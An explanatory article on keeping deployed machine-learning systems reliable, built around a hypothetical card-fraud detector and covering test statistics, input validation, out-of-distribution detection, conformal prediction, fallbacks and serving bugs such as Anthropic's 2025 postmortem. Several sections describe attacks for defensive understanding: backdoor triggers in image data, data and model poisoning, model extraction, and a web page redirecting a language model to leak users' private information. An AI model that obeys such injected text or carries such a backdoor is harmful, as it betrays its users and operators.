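# Keeping machine learning systems reliable and secure over long periods of operation

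## How a deployed model works and how its outputs go wrong

A predictive model is a computer program that uses a description of a case to guess something its user does not yet know, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or a patient has a disease. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, chooses the rule for making these guesses. It selects the rule from a very large set of candidates by comparing their guesses with the recorded true answers (labels) for past cases. Developers test the chosen rule, and an operator puts it into service, often for months or years. During that time, some inputs contain errors, hardware and software develop faults, the world changes, and people with something to gain try to cause wrong guesses. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs, components or surroundings differ from those its builders planned for. It is called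 adversarial robustness when someone causes the difference deliberately.

### What a test score promises

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses a story about archers to explain the main hazard of training. A coach has each archer take one shot and sends the best scorer to a competition. If the group contains enough poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky, and the coach will send the wrong person. Likewise, when training chooses among a great many candidate rules, some will fit the training data by luck. An extreme example is a rule that copies the label of the most similar training case. It makes no mistakes on the training data because each case is most similar to itself, so its perfect score can't be used to predict its accuracy on new cases.

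Developers therefore split their labelled data into three parts. They train models on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose among them, and keep the third (the test set) for a final measurement. Seldin warns that calling data a test set does not guarantee an unbiased score. If a team dislikes its first test result, trains a different kind of model and keeps it because it does better on the test set, the team has used the test set for selection and can no longer treat the new score as unbiased.

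How precise is a fair score? For *m* test cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured error rate misses the true one by more than ε:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2*m*ε²)

With 10,000 test cases, a model's measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate at 95% confidence. This bound holds for any model, training algorithm and training data, as *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses, so people can estimate how often a model errs without understanding how it works.

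For a test to be reliable, its cases must be independent draws from the distribution the model will meet in use, meaning how often each kind of case occurs and how often each kind goes with each label. *No Free Delivery Service* treats this as an assumption about data collection that nobody can guarantee. Researchers usually lack even a precise definition of the distribution, according to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of a well-known collection of small labelled images. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of car data from Italy, which may be adequate for a model used in Rome or Milan but not for one used in Tokyo. Testing the model on held-out Italian cars would not reveal the problem. Such a mismatch is called distribution shift, or drift if it develops while the system is running.

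The usual method of shuffling the data and splitting it at random can give misleading results even within one collection. *Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing* (2020) describes a project on sea-depth measurements that started this way and ran into two problems. Its examples came in sequences, so they were not independent, and they were too diverse to share one distribution. When neighbouring records resemble one another, shuffling puts near-copies of training examples into the test set, which makes the score too high. For data with a time order, Seldin suggests training on the earlier part and validating on the later part, which gives at least some idea of how performance varies over time.

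### A fraud detector and its measures

A hypothetical card-fraud detector scores 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It flags 2,000 payments, and 800 of those are fraudulent.

| Payments per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 1,200 | 997,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are true cases, here 800 of 2,000, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that the detector flags, here 1,200 of 999,000, or about 0.12%. The same 1,200 mistakes produce an excellent-looking false-positive rate and a poor-looking precision because legitimate payments outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1. Even 0.12% of legitimate payments is more than all the fraudulent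 payments the detector catches. Accuracy, the share of all payments classified correctly, is close to useless here because a program that flagged nothing would score about 99.9%, slightly above the detector's 99.86%.

How much a mistake matters depends on what it costs. In Seldin's example, missing a fire costs the owner 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000, so the alarm should ring even when the chance of a fire is only about 1 in 1,500. The bank faces the same trade-off when it sets the score above which the detector flags a payment. Lowering this threshold catches more fraud, but usually means that a smaller share of the flagged payments are fraudulent.

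The rarity of fraud limits how much a test can establish. A day's payments contain only 1,000 frauds, so Hoeffding's inequality gives recall only to within about 4.3 percentage points, however many legitimate payments the test includes. Precision also depends on the amount of fraud. If fraud halved to 500 payments a day and the detector still flagged the same shares of fraudulent and legitimate payments, precision would fall from 40% to 25%.

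Labels are available during testing but typically not when a deployed model makes its prediction, which is partly why *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) separates testing from deployment. The fraud detector's confirmed labels arrive after 60 days, so about 60 million payments are unlabeled at any moment. The bank retrains the model monthly. On the day of retraining, the newest payment with a confirmed label is 60 days old, and it is 90 days old by the time the next model takes over.

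### Where errors enter

The system passes through seven stages between the first record and the last label. Accidents and attacks can happen at each one.

| Stage | What can go wrong by accident | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | A merchant's feed drops a field or changes its unit | A fraud ring makes payments in order to plant them in the training data |
| Training | A bug lets test cases into the training set | A tampered software library alters the training |
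| Model file | The operator loads last month's file | An intruder swaps in a file with hidden behaviour |
| Serving software | The server scales amounts differently from the training code | Someone floods the server with costly requests |
| Input | A terminal sends the wrong country code | A thief shapes a payment to look like the cardholder's own |
| Output | A downstream program misreads the score | A thief tries stolen cards and learns from each refusal |
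| Later labels | A cardholder overlooks a small fraudulent charge | An accomplice disputes honest payments |

The output of the last stage is used in the first. A false label on today's payment becomes official after 60 days and is used in the next monthly retraining, so it affects the model 60 to 90 days after the payment.

Much of the risk comes from outside the operator's organization. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that third-party data may be wrong through carelessness or malice. Either way, the error can pass from a model trained on it to every model built on that one. The guidance divides a system's life into six stages, starting with planning. It lists drift as a risk in the last two stages (deployment, then operation and monitoring) and maliciously modified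 data as a risk in every stage except planning.

### Accident or attack

Erroneous inputs, faults and drift are unintended causes of wrong output. Deliberate causes include evasion, in which an attacker alters an input during use to make the model get it wrong; data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters training data; and model poisoning, in which the attacker alters a model that others build on. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes errors from attacks.

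A model's errors often don't show whether an attacker caused them. Suppose a fraud detector that used to miss 200 frauds a day starts missing 400. A payment processor may have begun sending amounts in cents, shopping habits may have changed, thieves may have worked out which payments pass, or an accomplice may have been filing false disputes for months. In each case the model applies its rule to the numbers it receives, and the missed frauds look much the same in the logs.

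A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They planted a backdoor in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats. Models trained on the altered data leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. The researchers found an equivalent weakness in the unaltered data, where adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture could produce the answer "tennis ball". They cite an earlier finding that deer antlers act as a similar natural trigger in another image collection.

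Operators still have to guess whether a change comes from drift or an attack. NSA's guidance offers a weak rule of thumb, that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attacker. Drift can also happen overnight, as when a data field's unit changes from miles to kilometres, an example from the same guidance, and a patient attacker can move slowly. The usual monitors do not settle the question either. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with fraud detection and similar systems, describes how thieves who imitate legitimate customers leave the input statistics looking normal while the model's decisions go wrong. Poisoning is worse in one respect, because it corrupts the labels the operator would otherwise use to check the model.

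The distinction between accidental errors and attacks still matters, because an attacker can deliberately repeat an error that would otherwise be rare. Suppose the fraud detector misjudges an unusual combination of amount, shop and hour that occurs in one fraudulent payment a day. The bank loses one payment a day, and the error barely affects test results. But a thief who discovers the combination can use it for every payment, so average performance on past cases is a poor guide to the losses an attacker could cause.

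### What attackers want, know and control

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard vocabulary for deliberate attacks on machine learning systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy in March 2025 and plans to update it annually. It excludes accidental flaws and sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

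An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, such as approving a thief's payment. An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. For instance, an attacker can send inputs that take unusually long to process, so that legitimate payments have to wait. An attack on confidentiality extracts information the operator meant to keep secret, such as how the model works or whether a given customer's payments were in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify both examples as attacks on "privacy", the usual term in their field, and note that traditional cybersecurity uses "confidentiality".

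A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and, under the taxonomy's strict definition, everything else about the system, including its training data. An employee who leaves with the model file and its documentation comes close. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the white-box case mainly to find out how a system holds up against the worst adversary. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as when a thief tries cards and watches which payments clear. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as a former analyst who remembers which features of a payment the detector uses but has never seen the parameters. An attacker can also gain knowledge by reconstructing a working copy of the model from its answers, then test attacks on the copy. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards a stronger attack.

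One taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. With control of training data, the attacker adds or changes records before the bank trains on them. With control of the model, he changes its parameters directly. With control of the source code, he alters the program that does the training, perhaps through an open-source library. Control of testing data means being able to change inputs after deployment, as when a thief splits one large purchase into several small ones. Query access is the ability to submit inputs and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can insert training cases but cannot choose their labels, as when a thief pays with stolen cards but has no say in which payments the bank later records as fraud. Backdoor attacks demand more of the attacker, who usually has to plant a trigger in the training data and later present it in an input.

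### Generative models

Generative models, which produce text, images or other content resembling their training data, share most of these weaknesses. In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, data poisoning, model poisoning and model extraction apply to both predictive and generative systems. Like a predictive system, a chatbot depends on training data that strangers can alter, on a model file and on serving software. Its test scores are, if anything, harder to interpret. According to *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, large language models train on such a wide range of text that it becomes unclear which tasks fall inside the training distribution.

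Attackers of generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the system to do something it is able to do but its owner has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon. A fraud detector returns only a score, so its owner has nothing comparable to forbid. A language model also receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so a web page it reads to answer a question can contain a sentence that redirects it, perhaps to pass on the user's private information. The taxonomy therefore lists control over the documents and pages the model will read as an additional capability for attackers of generative systems.

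Generative systems also differ from predictive ones in how the work is divided. Different organisations often collect the data, train a general-purpose model, adapt it and build products on it, so a flaw in one widely used model can reach many applications whose developers never saw its training data. The two classes overlap, because some operators use a generative model for a predictive task, such as judging whether a product review is favourable. Such a system can be vulnerable both to poisoned training data and to instructions hidden in the review.

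## Handling erroneous and unfamiliar inputs

### Confident answers to broken inputs

A model computes an output from whatever numbers it receives, and it usually has no output that means "this record is broken". Suppose a fraud detector adds up its evidence into a score *z* and converts that score into a fraud probability with 1/(1 + e^−*z*). For one kind of payment, *z* starts at −5 and rises by 0.002 for each dollar spent. A $50 payment gives *z* = −4.9 and a fraud probability of 0.7%. If the merchant's system starts sending amounts in cents, the same payment arrives as 5,000, *z* becomes 5, and the probability rises to 99.3%.

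Classifiers that choose among several answers generally use the softmax function, which turns the raw score *z*ₖ for each answer (its logit) into a probability:

pₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A classifier's softmax probabilities add up to 1 for any input, including a meaningless one, and the exponential in softmax turns modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, the probability of its top answer averaged 91%.

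Extreme inputs can make neural networks overconfident. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that if one keeps scaling an input up, a single affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) eventually describes the whole network. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest and the rest usually keeps widening and the top probability approaches 100%. Switching from dollars to cents similarly scales up one part of an input. The paper proposes adding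 an extra class whose probability dominates far from the training data.

Many erroneous inputs fall within the normal range, which makes them harder to notice than extreme values. If the distance between the shop and the cardholder's home is missing and the software fills in zero, the payment appears to have been made at the cardholder's home. A separate field recording that the value was missing helps, provided that the training data also had missing values. A temperature sensor stuck at 21 °C sends plausible readings, and only their lack of variation reveals the fault.

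Training-serving mismatch occurs when the training program and the live program compute the same feature differently. Suppose a fraud detector uses the number of payments on a card in the past 24 hours. The training program counts them in a complete database, but the live program uses a stream that runs ten minutes late, so it misses the burst of purchases that often follows a theft. The model learned that a high count suggests fraud, but the live count is too low during that burst. An offline test won't reveal the problem because it uses the training program's counts.

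### Checking data before the model uses it

In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, an account of Google's work on errors in input data, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) pointed out that such errors can cancel out the benefits of a better or faster algorithm. They proposed treating training and serving data as a production asset on a par with the algorithm. In practice this means checking incoming data automatically, much as engineers test code.

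The simplest check compares each input against a schema, which lists the expected fields with their types and permitted values. In payment data, this catches a nonexistent country code or text in the amount field. A range check then rules out a negative amount or an hour of 25. A $50 payment recorded as 5,000 passes both checks because people occasionally spend $5,000.

Other faults show up only across many records. If the shop's postcode was missing from 2% of training payments and is missing from 30% this morning, each record may be valid but something has broken upstream. Operators therefore track how often each field is missing and compare the distribution of its values with the training data. They need to run these comparisons separately for each merchant or data feed, because if a small merchant started reporting amounts in cents, its typical amount would rise a hundredfold but the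 bank-wide figures would barely change.

The size of a difference is a better trigger for an alarm than its statistical significance. With 1,000,000 payments a day, the standard error on a 50% share is 0.05 percentage points, so a harmless move from 50% to 50.2% is four standard errors. An operator can instead set the alarm to go off when any country's share of payments changes by more than, say, three percentage points. Whole populations of inputs also change for genuine reasons, which calls for different alarms. An operator can check for training-serving mismatch more directly by saving the features as the live system computed them, recomputing them with the training program, and comparing the two versions record by record. Any difference too large to come from rounding needs an explanation.

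False alarms are the main drawback of these checks. A system with 300 fields, four checks on each and a 0.5% daily false-alarm rate per check produces six false alarms a day, and engineers soon stop reading them. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that improved the precision of such alarms by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier baseline in a case study at Meta. Whether engineers would find the result tolerable also depends on the starting precision, since doubling a precision of 10% still leaves four alarms in five false.

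Writing the rules also takes work. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes a tool from Amazon that automatically suggests constraints based on a profile of the existing data. Somebody still has to read the suggestions, because a profile taken while a feed was broken will present the broken values as normal.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input can pass all of these checks and still be unlike anything in the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the operator sets a threshold above which the system doesn't use the model's answer.

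*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar input. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but its correct label is unchanged, as when noise or blur degrades a photograph of a cat. Ideally the model still classifies it as a cat. Developers often train on artificially corrupted copies to achieve this, though it mainly helps with the corruptions they anticipated. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has never learned, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The system should reject such an input because none of the labels it can assign is correct.

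Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the standard baseline, which treats an input as suspicious when its largest softmax probability is low. The method can work even though the digit classifier was 91% confident on noise, because it was usually even more confident about real digits. The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The baseline scored 90% at distinguishing noise from digits. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, it scored 80% on tweets and only 61% on blog posts, which resemble newspaper prose more closely.

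Later detectors use more of the network's internal state, and they still have trouble with similar-looking inputs. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. They report the best detector's result on each collection of unfamiliar images:

| Unfamiliar images | Share wrongly accepted |
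|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a hand-checked collection | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that, on careful re-examination, belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". Human annotators had already mislabeled these images, so 65% is closer to a worst case than to what an operator should expect in normal use.

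The choice of model also matters a great deal. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses models trained on images and text together. It reports a wrong-acceptance rate of 60.9% on NINCO and 18.2% on pictures of textures.

The claim that "near" cases are hard is partly circular. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the widely used OpenOOD benchmark sorts its ImageNet test sets into near and far by how difficult they are to detect. But for the small-image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, OpenOOD sorts by similarity of content and appearance, and near cases are still harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports that 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images were wrongly accepted, compared with 0.01% of handwritten digits.

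### Why similar inputs get through

Classifiers are trained only to tell their own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in its internal representation. A detector that measured distance from the training data in that representation reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Detectors that use only the logits have even less information. *CORE* (2026) explains that logits keep only the part of the representation that the classifier uses to choose a class, so these detectors cannot detect an unfamiliar image with confident logits.

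Uncertainty also has more than one cause. A blurred cat that could pass for a dog is a familiar input with an uncertain label. A confidence-based detector may reject it, yet accept an aeroplane that the model confidently misclassifies. Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach tests for the wrong thing, and that larger models and ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are combined) don't fix this.

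Rozumnyi and colleagues offer a partial counterexample. They gave a model trained on images and text the names of classes outside ImageNet, so that it could match pictures to those as well. With the correct names for all the unfamiliar images, the rate of wrong acceptance fell to 6.0% for the best model. With names generated by a language model as near relatives of each ImageNet class, the rate was 51.3%. The model's representation therefore contained the necessary distinctions, but someone had to specify which ones the detector should use, and an operator can't list everything that might turn up. Li and colleagues similarly found that the features best suited to detecting one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

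The bank also has to test the particular pair of classifier and detector it plans to use. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 models that shared one architecture and one training collection but differed in training method. Detection tended to improve with model accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard model, and got slightly worse beyond that. No detector was best throughout.

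Detectors also reject inputs they should accept. For example, a payment to a newly opened shop looks unfamiliar, but most such payments are legitimate. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in models that read a table of labelled examples and classify new rows without retraining. When the familiar-class test rows came from new entities, such as merchants or users absent from the table, all eight detectors lost between 5 and 16 AUROC points. On one table of gesture recordings, median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar sources, 0.51 for known gestures from new sources, and 0.76 for an unknown gesture. A confidence threshold on that table would tend to reject known gestures from new sources before the unknown gesture. Random test splits hide this failure because they put rows from every merchant in both the table and the test set.

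Wu and colleagues' remedy is to remove some merchants from the table, score their rows as if they were new, and use the results as the standard for legitimate newcomers. Across 14 tables, this beat a distance-based detector tuned to tolerate new entities by 7.4 AUROC points. Without this remedy, the conventional models they tested lost less on new entities than the table-reading models did (2.1 and 5.1 points, against 8.5 to 9.2), so a bank with an ordinary fraud model may have a milder problem.

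### Calibration and abstention

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so 40% of payments scored 0.40 should be fraudulent. To check this, the operator groups past cases by score and compares each group's average score with its actual fraud rate. The fraud detector's flags are right 40% of the time, so if the flagged payments have an average score of 0.70, the model is badly overconfident. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 reduces a logit of 4 to 2 and its probability from 98% to 88%, but the ranking of payments by score stays the same.

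Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 0.1% of payments were fraudulent, a program that gave every payment a fraud probability of 0.1% would be calibrated on average but couldn't help the bank catch fraud. Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. If fraud halved, a score of 0.40 would overstate the risk, for the same reason that the detector's precision would fall. The bank wouldn't find out until it received the labels.

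Once scores carry some information about errors, the system can decline to decide the doubtful cases. This is abstention, and it trades a lower error rate for a smaller share of cases decided. The fraud detector makes 1,400 mistakes a day (1,200 false flags and 200 missed frauds). Suppose it sends the payments closest to its flagging threshold to people, with these invented results:

| Payments sent to people | Share decided automatically | Mistakes among those decided | Error rate | Mistakes removed per 100 reviews |
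|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,400 | 0.140% | – |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.100% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 700 | 0.071% | 7 |

The first thousand reviews remove 400 mistakes, and the next nine thousand remove only 300 more. The model is confidently wrong about the remaining 700 payments, so finding them by widening the band further would take many reviews per mistake.

A score that is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs can be bad at detecting mistakes. In experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, the largest softmax probability separated right from wrong answers on familiar images with an AUROC of about 85%. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, reached about 90% at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones but only 50%, no better than chance, at separating right from wrong answers. An operator who wants to detect both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs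 probably needs two scores.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. For example, it might use 999 labelled cases held out from training, with a target of leaving the true answer out of the set at most 10% of the time.

1. For each of the 999 cases, compute a misfit score: 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer.
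2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold, because (999 + 1) × 0.90 = 900.
3. For a new case, put every answer whose misfit score is at or below the threshold into the set.

If the 900th smallest score is 0.70, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A payment with a fraud probability of 2% gets the set {legitimate}. One with a fraud probability of 45% gets {legitimate, fraudulent}, which amounts to abstaining.

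The proof ranks the new case's misfit score, computed for its true answer, together with the 999 old ones. If all 1,000 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000 (leaving ties aside). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, which is exactly when it is no larger than the threshold. The proof doesn't require a good model, but a poor one produces larger, less useful sets.

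The 90% rate is an average over possible calibration samples. With a particular sample of 999, the true rate will usually fall between about 88% and 92%. The rate is also an average over fraudulent and legitimate payments together, which is a serious weakness when fraud is rare. A random sample of 999 payments contains about one fraud, so the bank could meet its target without ever including "fraudulent" in a set.

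The bank can instead calibrate on 999 confirmed frauds, about a day's worth. (Calibrating each group separately is called Mondrian conformal prediction.) If the 900th smallest misfit score among these frauds is 0.97, the bank flags every payment with a fraud probability of at least 3% as possibly fraudulent, and can expect to flag at least 90% of new frauds. The guarantee doesn't limit how many legitimate payments the bank also flags.

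The method's weakest point in practice is its assumption of exchangeability. The newest confirmed frauds are 60 days old, and thieves change their habits. If this month's thieves have learned to make payments that score lower, fewer than 90% of their payments will clear the threshold, and the calculation will not show the drop. The method by Wu and colleagues relies on a similar assumption, because its held-out merchants represent future merchants only if both come from the same population.

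### Designing a fallback

A fallback takes over when the model is unfit to decide. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, list a mechanism for handing control to a human among their checks for technical robustness, alongside calibrated confidence scores and redundant components. For card payments a person is often too slow, since the customer is standing at the till. The bank might settle on something like this:

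| Trigger | What decides |
|---|---|
| The amount is missing or invalid | The terminal resends it; failing that, fixed rules |
| The payment looks unfamiliar | Fixed rules at once, a reviewer afterwards |
| The score falls in the abstention band | A reviewer, with the payment on hold if the purchase can wait |
| The model doesn't answer in time | An earlier model or fixed rules |
| Many records from one feed fail validation | Fixed rules for that feed until an engineer repairs it |

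The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. If amounts arrive in cents instead of dollars, a rule that blocks payments over $2,000 will misfire just as the model does, and an earlier model that reads the same faulty features won't help either.

Reviewers' time is the tightest constraint. Twenty people who each handle 50 cases a day can review 1,000 payments a day. A detector set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the usual setting in benchmarks, would reject about 50,000 of the bank's payments a day. To stay within 1,000, it would have to accept at least 99.9% of familiar payments, and at that threshold it would let through more unfamiliar ones than the benchmark figures suggest. Failures also come in bursts. If a feed carrying 3% of payments drops a field, 30,000 cases arrive at once. The bank needs to decide in advance which cases reviewers take first, probably those with the largest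 expected loss, and what happens to the rest. One option is to approve small payments and decline large ones. Without such a rule, the outcome depends on what the software does when the queue is full.

Adding a second model helps less if it was trained on the same data as the first, because their mistakes won't be independent. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds a day and each model misses 200 of them. If their mistakes were independent, both models would miss the same fraud only 4% of the time, or 40 times a day. But suppose cardholders often overlook small fraudulent charges, so that these enter the training data as legitimate. Both models will learn that small charges are harmless, and they might miss 150 of the same frauds. A third model trained on those labels would probably miss most of them too. Disagreement between such models is still a useful reason to abstain, but their agreement is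 weak evidence that they are right. An independent check has to draw on different information, so texting the cardholder to ask whether the payment is theirs may help more than adding another model.

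## Faults in hardware, software and serving

A model's parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed between retrainings, but its outputs can still change. The outputs also depend on the chips that do the arithmetic, the software that sends requests to those chips, the settings a supplier chooses and, in some systems, records saved from earlier use. A fault in any of these can produce a wrong answer to a valid input, so input checks won't reveal it.

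### Identical requests, different answers

Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round the result of each addition. If they keep three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a neural network adds up long lists of numbers, so the order of addition often affects the last digits of its output.

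In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of these differences in large language models to a cause other than random timing, which people often blame. A graphics processor (GPU) splits work among many cores, and if it added each core's result as it arrived, the order would vary. But the routines these models use to produce text rarely depend on which core finishes first, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

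A user who repeats a request may get a different result, mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch depends on how busy the service is. When a batch is too small to keep all the cores busy, the software splits each long sum into pieces and shares them among the cores. This changes the order of addition, which can change the result.

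Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model set to always choose the most probable token. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every text. The texts diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

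The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the software can always cut a list of 1,000 items into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces according to how many cores are free. With this change all 1,000 texts were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the same approach in another serving program usually caused a slowdown of 25% to 45%, with an average of about 34%.

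Rounding affects the fraud detector much less because each payment gets a single score. If 1,000 payments a day score within 0.01 of the flagging threshold, spread evenly, and rounding moves scores by at most 0.000001, it could change about one decision every ten days.

The differences can do more harm during reinforcement learning, in which one program runs the model to generate answers and another adjusts the model's parameters to favour the good ones. The two programs may compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Making the two programs agree exactly prevented the collapse, as did a statistical correction for the mismatch.

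Determinism also makes other faults easier to find. An operator can save reference inputs with their outputs, then replay the inputs later and compare the results. If outputs vary with the load, the operator has to allow for small differences and may miss a minor fault, but with deterministic software, any difference on the same type of chip and software version needs an explanation.

### Serving errors

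Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of serving errors. Anthropic makes the Claude language models and runs them on three types of hardware. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse:

| Bug | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix released from September 4 |
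| Output corruption | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors | Rolled back September 2 |
| Compiler bug | Late August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the options | Rolled back September 4–12, depending on the model |

The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

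In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the compiler bug, a separate fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear.

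Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. It released the routing fix 30 days after the bug appeared. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so engineers couldn't infer a single cause from the complaints.

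A benchmark can miss such a bug because the drop in score can be smaller than the sampling error. If a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of its score is about 1.3 percentage points, while a fault that ruined 0.8% of answers would lower the score by about 0.6 points. A benchmark that bypasses the live routing system wouldn't detect a routing bug at all. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

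Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One of the problems it describes began on March 26 with a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's inactivity. The software should have deleted the model's older reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

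Both explanations come from Anthropic, the company responsible, and outsiders could see only the symptoms. Fortune (2026) quoted a user who welcomed the second explanation but doubted that Anthropic had resolved every issue.

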